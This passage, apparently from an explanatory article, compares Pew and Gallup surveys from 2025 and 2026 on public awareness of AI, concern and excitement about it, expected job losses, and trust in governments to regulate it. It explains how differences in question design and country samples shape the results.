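Interviewers asked the survey's 28,333 respondents outside the United States how much they had heard or read about AI, whether its growing use in daily life made them more concerned or more excited, and how much they trusted various governments to regulate it.

In the United States, Pew asked about trust in March and about awareness and concern in June, in separate rounds of its panel. It therefore could not check whether the Americans who worry about AI also distrust its regulators, and it left the United States out of such comparisons.

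A median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing at all. Awareness tended to be higher in richer countries, and its correlation with GDP per person was 0.81, not far below the 0.87 that Poushter had found for internet use in 2015. In Kenya, where GDP per person is about $2,200, 12% had heard a lot, compared with 47% in the United States, where it is about $86,000. South Korea was an exception. Only 21% of South Koreans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 30% of South Africans.

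On the second question, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. "Equally" was the most common answer in 15 countries. People who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited in all of the 25 countries except Israel (29% more excited, 21% more concerned) and South Korea (22% and 16%).

Some low figures for concern partly reflect missing answers. In India, 19% were more concerned than excited, but about a quarter of respondents there did not answer the question. Among those who did, the share was 26%. Nearly all South Korean respondents answered, so their 16% is stronger evidence of low concern.

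Within many countries, people who had heard more about AI were more positive about it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about it, 39% were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. By contrast, countries where more people had heard a lot about AI tended to have more people who were mainly concerned about it. The correlation was about 0.36 across the 25 countries with both figures published, though with so few countries it could easily be chance.

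Awareness of AI and concern about it varied by age. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. The older group was more likely to be mainly concerned about it (59% to 18%). Older adults were more concerned than younger adults in at least 18 countries. In the United States, the gap in concern was only 7 points, because 47% of younger Americans were also mainly concerned. Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in some countries, including the United Kingdom (47% to 32%).

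### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The third question was whether people trusted their own country, the European Union (EU), the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the table, "trust" combines "a lot" and "some", and "distrust" combines "not too much" and "none".

| Median across 25 countries | Trust | Distrust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
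| EU | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The EU's median was 54% in the nine member countries surveyed and 48% in the other 16. Even the median outside the EU was well above the results for the United States and China.

Trust in the great powers to regulate AI was related to their public image, a subject Poushter had studied earlier. In every surveyed country outside the United States, people with a favourable view of the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view trusted it, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Turks who liked China were also more likely to trust China (55% to 21%), and Poles who liked the EU were more likely to trust the EU (61% to 17%).

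Most likely, many people have no particular opinion of American or Chinese AI policy and answer based on what they think of the country. In the median country, only about a third of people had heard a lot about AI, and far fewer can have followed how foreign governments regulate it. The 53% for the EU is therefore not good evidence of what people think of European AI rules. But the figures are still useful to a government that wants others to adopt its rules, since distrust of the country may count against the rules whatever they contain.

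Party politics had a similar effect. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI. In the United States, which had a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and independents who lean Republican did so, compared with 36% of Democrats and independents who lean Democratic. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of the right-wing populist AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left. Turkey was the only country where people on the left were clearly more likely than those on the right to trust the United States (30% to 16%).

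In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited group did, compared with 16% of the concerned group. Greeks were also unusual in trusting their own country (22%) less than the EU (38%), the United States (37%) or China (34%).

### Americans and the AI race

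In July 2026, Poushter was the sole author of a short read, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted between 22 and 28 June. When asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% chose China and 12% the United States, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% to 30%), and women were more likely than men to do so (41% to 31%). Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to put China ahead (36% each), but non-users were more often unsure (38% to 28%). The many "not sure" answers suggest that a lot of Americans have no firm belief about who is winning.

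A Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries found that most now see China ahead of the United States in AI capability but trust it less, according to *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026). Pew similarly found in 2025 that only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI.

In Poushter's short read, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. The share who said it was extremely or very important was higher among people aged 65 and over (56%) than among those under 30 (26%), and higher among Republicans (54%) than among Democrats (34%). About half (51%) expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected it to narrow the gap.

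### Thirty-seven countries in 2026

In September 2026, Pew published a larger survey of views on AI, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert, 2026), which covered 37 countries. The report builds on the one Poushter led in 2025, but he is not on its byline. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

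A median of 37% were more concerned than excited, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. The 2025 medians were 34% and 42%, but they came from 25 countries, so the 3-point difference could reflect the 12 extra countries rather than a change in opinion. The report's subtitle describes growing awareness, but growing concern only "in some places".

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, according to a topline from Pew Research Center (2026). The margin of error for the difference is about 2.4 points, so the rise may be noise.

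The new subject was employment. More people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years than expected it to increase the number. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reported that 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs, making them the third most pessimistic public in the survey. Southern's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026) reported that pessimism was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. Fagan, quoted in The News International, linked this to awareness. People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and people who have heard more are more likely to expect job losses.

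That can be consistent with the 2025 finding that better-informed people were more excited, because somebody can enjoy using AI and still expect it to replace workers. South Korea is the best example. It had the lowest share of mainly concerned people in 2025, yet roughly seven in ten South Koreans or more expected AI to cost jobs in 2026. Opinion there may have shifted within the year, but it seems at least as likely that some people were already worried about jobs and only reported it when asked specifically.

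The age pattern changes with the question too. In 2025, older people in Canada, France and Sweden were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. In 2026, adults under 35 in those countries, as well as in Singapore, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, were more likely than older adults to expect job losses. This may be because young people have most of their working lives ahead of them. In the United States, young adults used to be less pessimistic than the middle-aged but have caught up. The share of Americans under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among those aged 65 and over it rose from 58% to 63%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

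Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gave the number of countries and regions compared as 12, so the other five were probably high-income. Headlines about these results are easy to misread as showing a dramatic reversal from the 2025 medians of 27% for China and 53% for the EU.

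Most of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results probably comes from the choice of countries. The places where China came first in 2026 included Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Palestinian territories, none of which Pew surveyed for the 2025 report. In the nine middle-income countries that report did include (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey), the medians were already 39% for China, 42% for the EU and 50% for the United States. The larger difference is in the US median, which was 35% in 2026, but Pakistanis and Palestinians have often had a poor opinion of the United States. Some real change is still plausible, because views of China improved in many countries over the same year and trust tends to follow those views.

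### Gallup's more positive answer

Six days after Pew's September report, the polling company Gallup published results that seemed to contradict it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) covers the first 37 countries in a study with Microsoft that will eventually include about 140. In 34 of the 37, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, majorities of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

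The two organisations asked different questions of somewhat different people.

| | Pew, 2025 | Gallup, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The increased use of AI in daily life | AI, introduced with examples of tools and uses |
| Answers | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | Yes or no to each of several feelings |
| Who answered | All adults | Adults who had heard of AI |
| Result | Concern ahead of excitement in 23 of 25 countries | Positive feelings ahead in 34 of 37 countries |

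Gallup had first tried a question closer to Pew's. Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Interviewers asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many refused to choose. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup then switched to separate questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. Microsoft has an interest in good news about AI because it sells AI products, but the interviews give a sound reason for the change.

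Pew's "equally" option solves part of the problem, since nobody has to pick a side, but it still discards information. Pew would count the woman in the trial as "more excited than concerned" and would not record her worry. In Gallup's survey, she could report both a positive feeling and worry.

An invented example shows how much this can change the results. Suppose 100 adults answer Pew's question roughly as the median country did, with 34 more concerned, 42 equally concerned and excited, 16 more excited and 8 not answering. The same people are then asked about each feeling separately, as in Gallup's survey. The 16 report only positive feelings. The 42 all report a positive feeling, and 32 of them also report a negative one (the other ten are "concerned" about AI in society but would not call themselves worried or sad). The 34 all report a negative feeling, and half of them also report a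 positive one. Pew's question would therefore show about twice as many people more concerned than more excited, while Gallup's would show 75 people with positive feelings and 66 with negative ones.

Other evidence suggests that mixed feelings are this common. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the market research company Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness about AI were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both.

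Gallup's decision to skip people who had never heard of AI probably also raised its positive results. A median of 81% had heard of AI tools, so in a typical country about a fifth of adults were not asked how they felt about AI. Pew's 2025 results suggest that people who know little about AI tend to be less excited about it. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, wrote that a median of 43% used AI tools daily, but *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a news agency report in ABC Color, put the share who had never used AI at 57%. The two figures add up to 100, so the 43% is almost certainly the share who had ever used it. Many of the people who gave Gallup positive answers had therefore never used AI.

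The order of the options could matter as well. In the American version of its question, Pew rotates the two one-sided answers and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. People surveyed by telephone tend to favour the last option. The median for "equally" was 46% across the 13 countries that Pew surveyed by telephone in 2025, compared with 38% in both the United States and Australia, where it used online panels. Two online countries are too few to be conclusive, but if Pew kept the same order abroad, some of the ambivalence in the countries surveyed by telephone may come from the method.

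The lists of countries differ too, though both 2026 surveys covered 37. Pew's included France, while Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. The two organisations agree on the United States, which had the joint highest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's 2025 survey and was one of Gallup's three exceptions, along with Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Diego-Rosell suggested that where people already feel a lot of worry or stress, some of it may affect their answers about AI.

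He also told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", with the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta near the top. Pew's 2025 figures only partly support this. Concern was high in Canada (45%) and Australia (49%), but the Netherlands (34%) was at the median, and Germany (29%) and Sweden (31%) were below it. Brazil (48%) was close to the top. If Germans answer Gallup as they answered Pew, Gallup's pending results for Germany will make the Western pattern look weaker.
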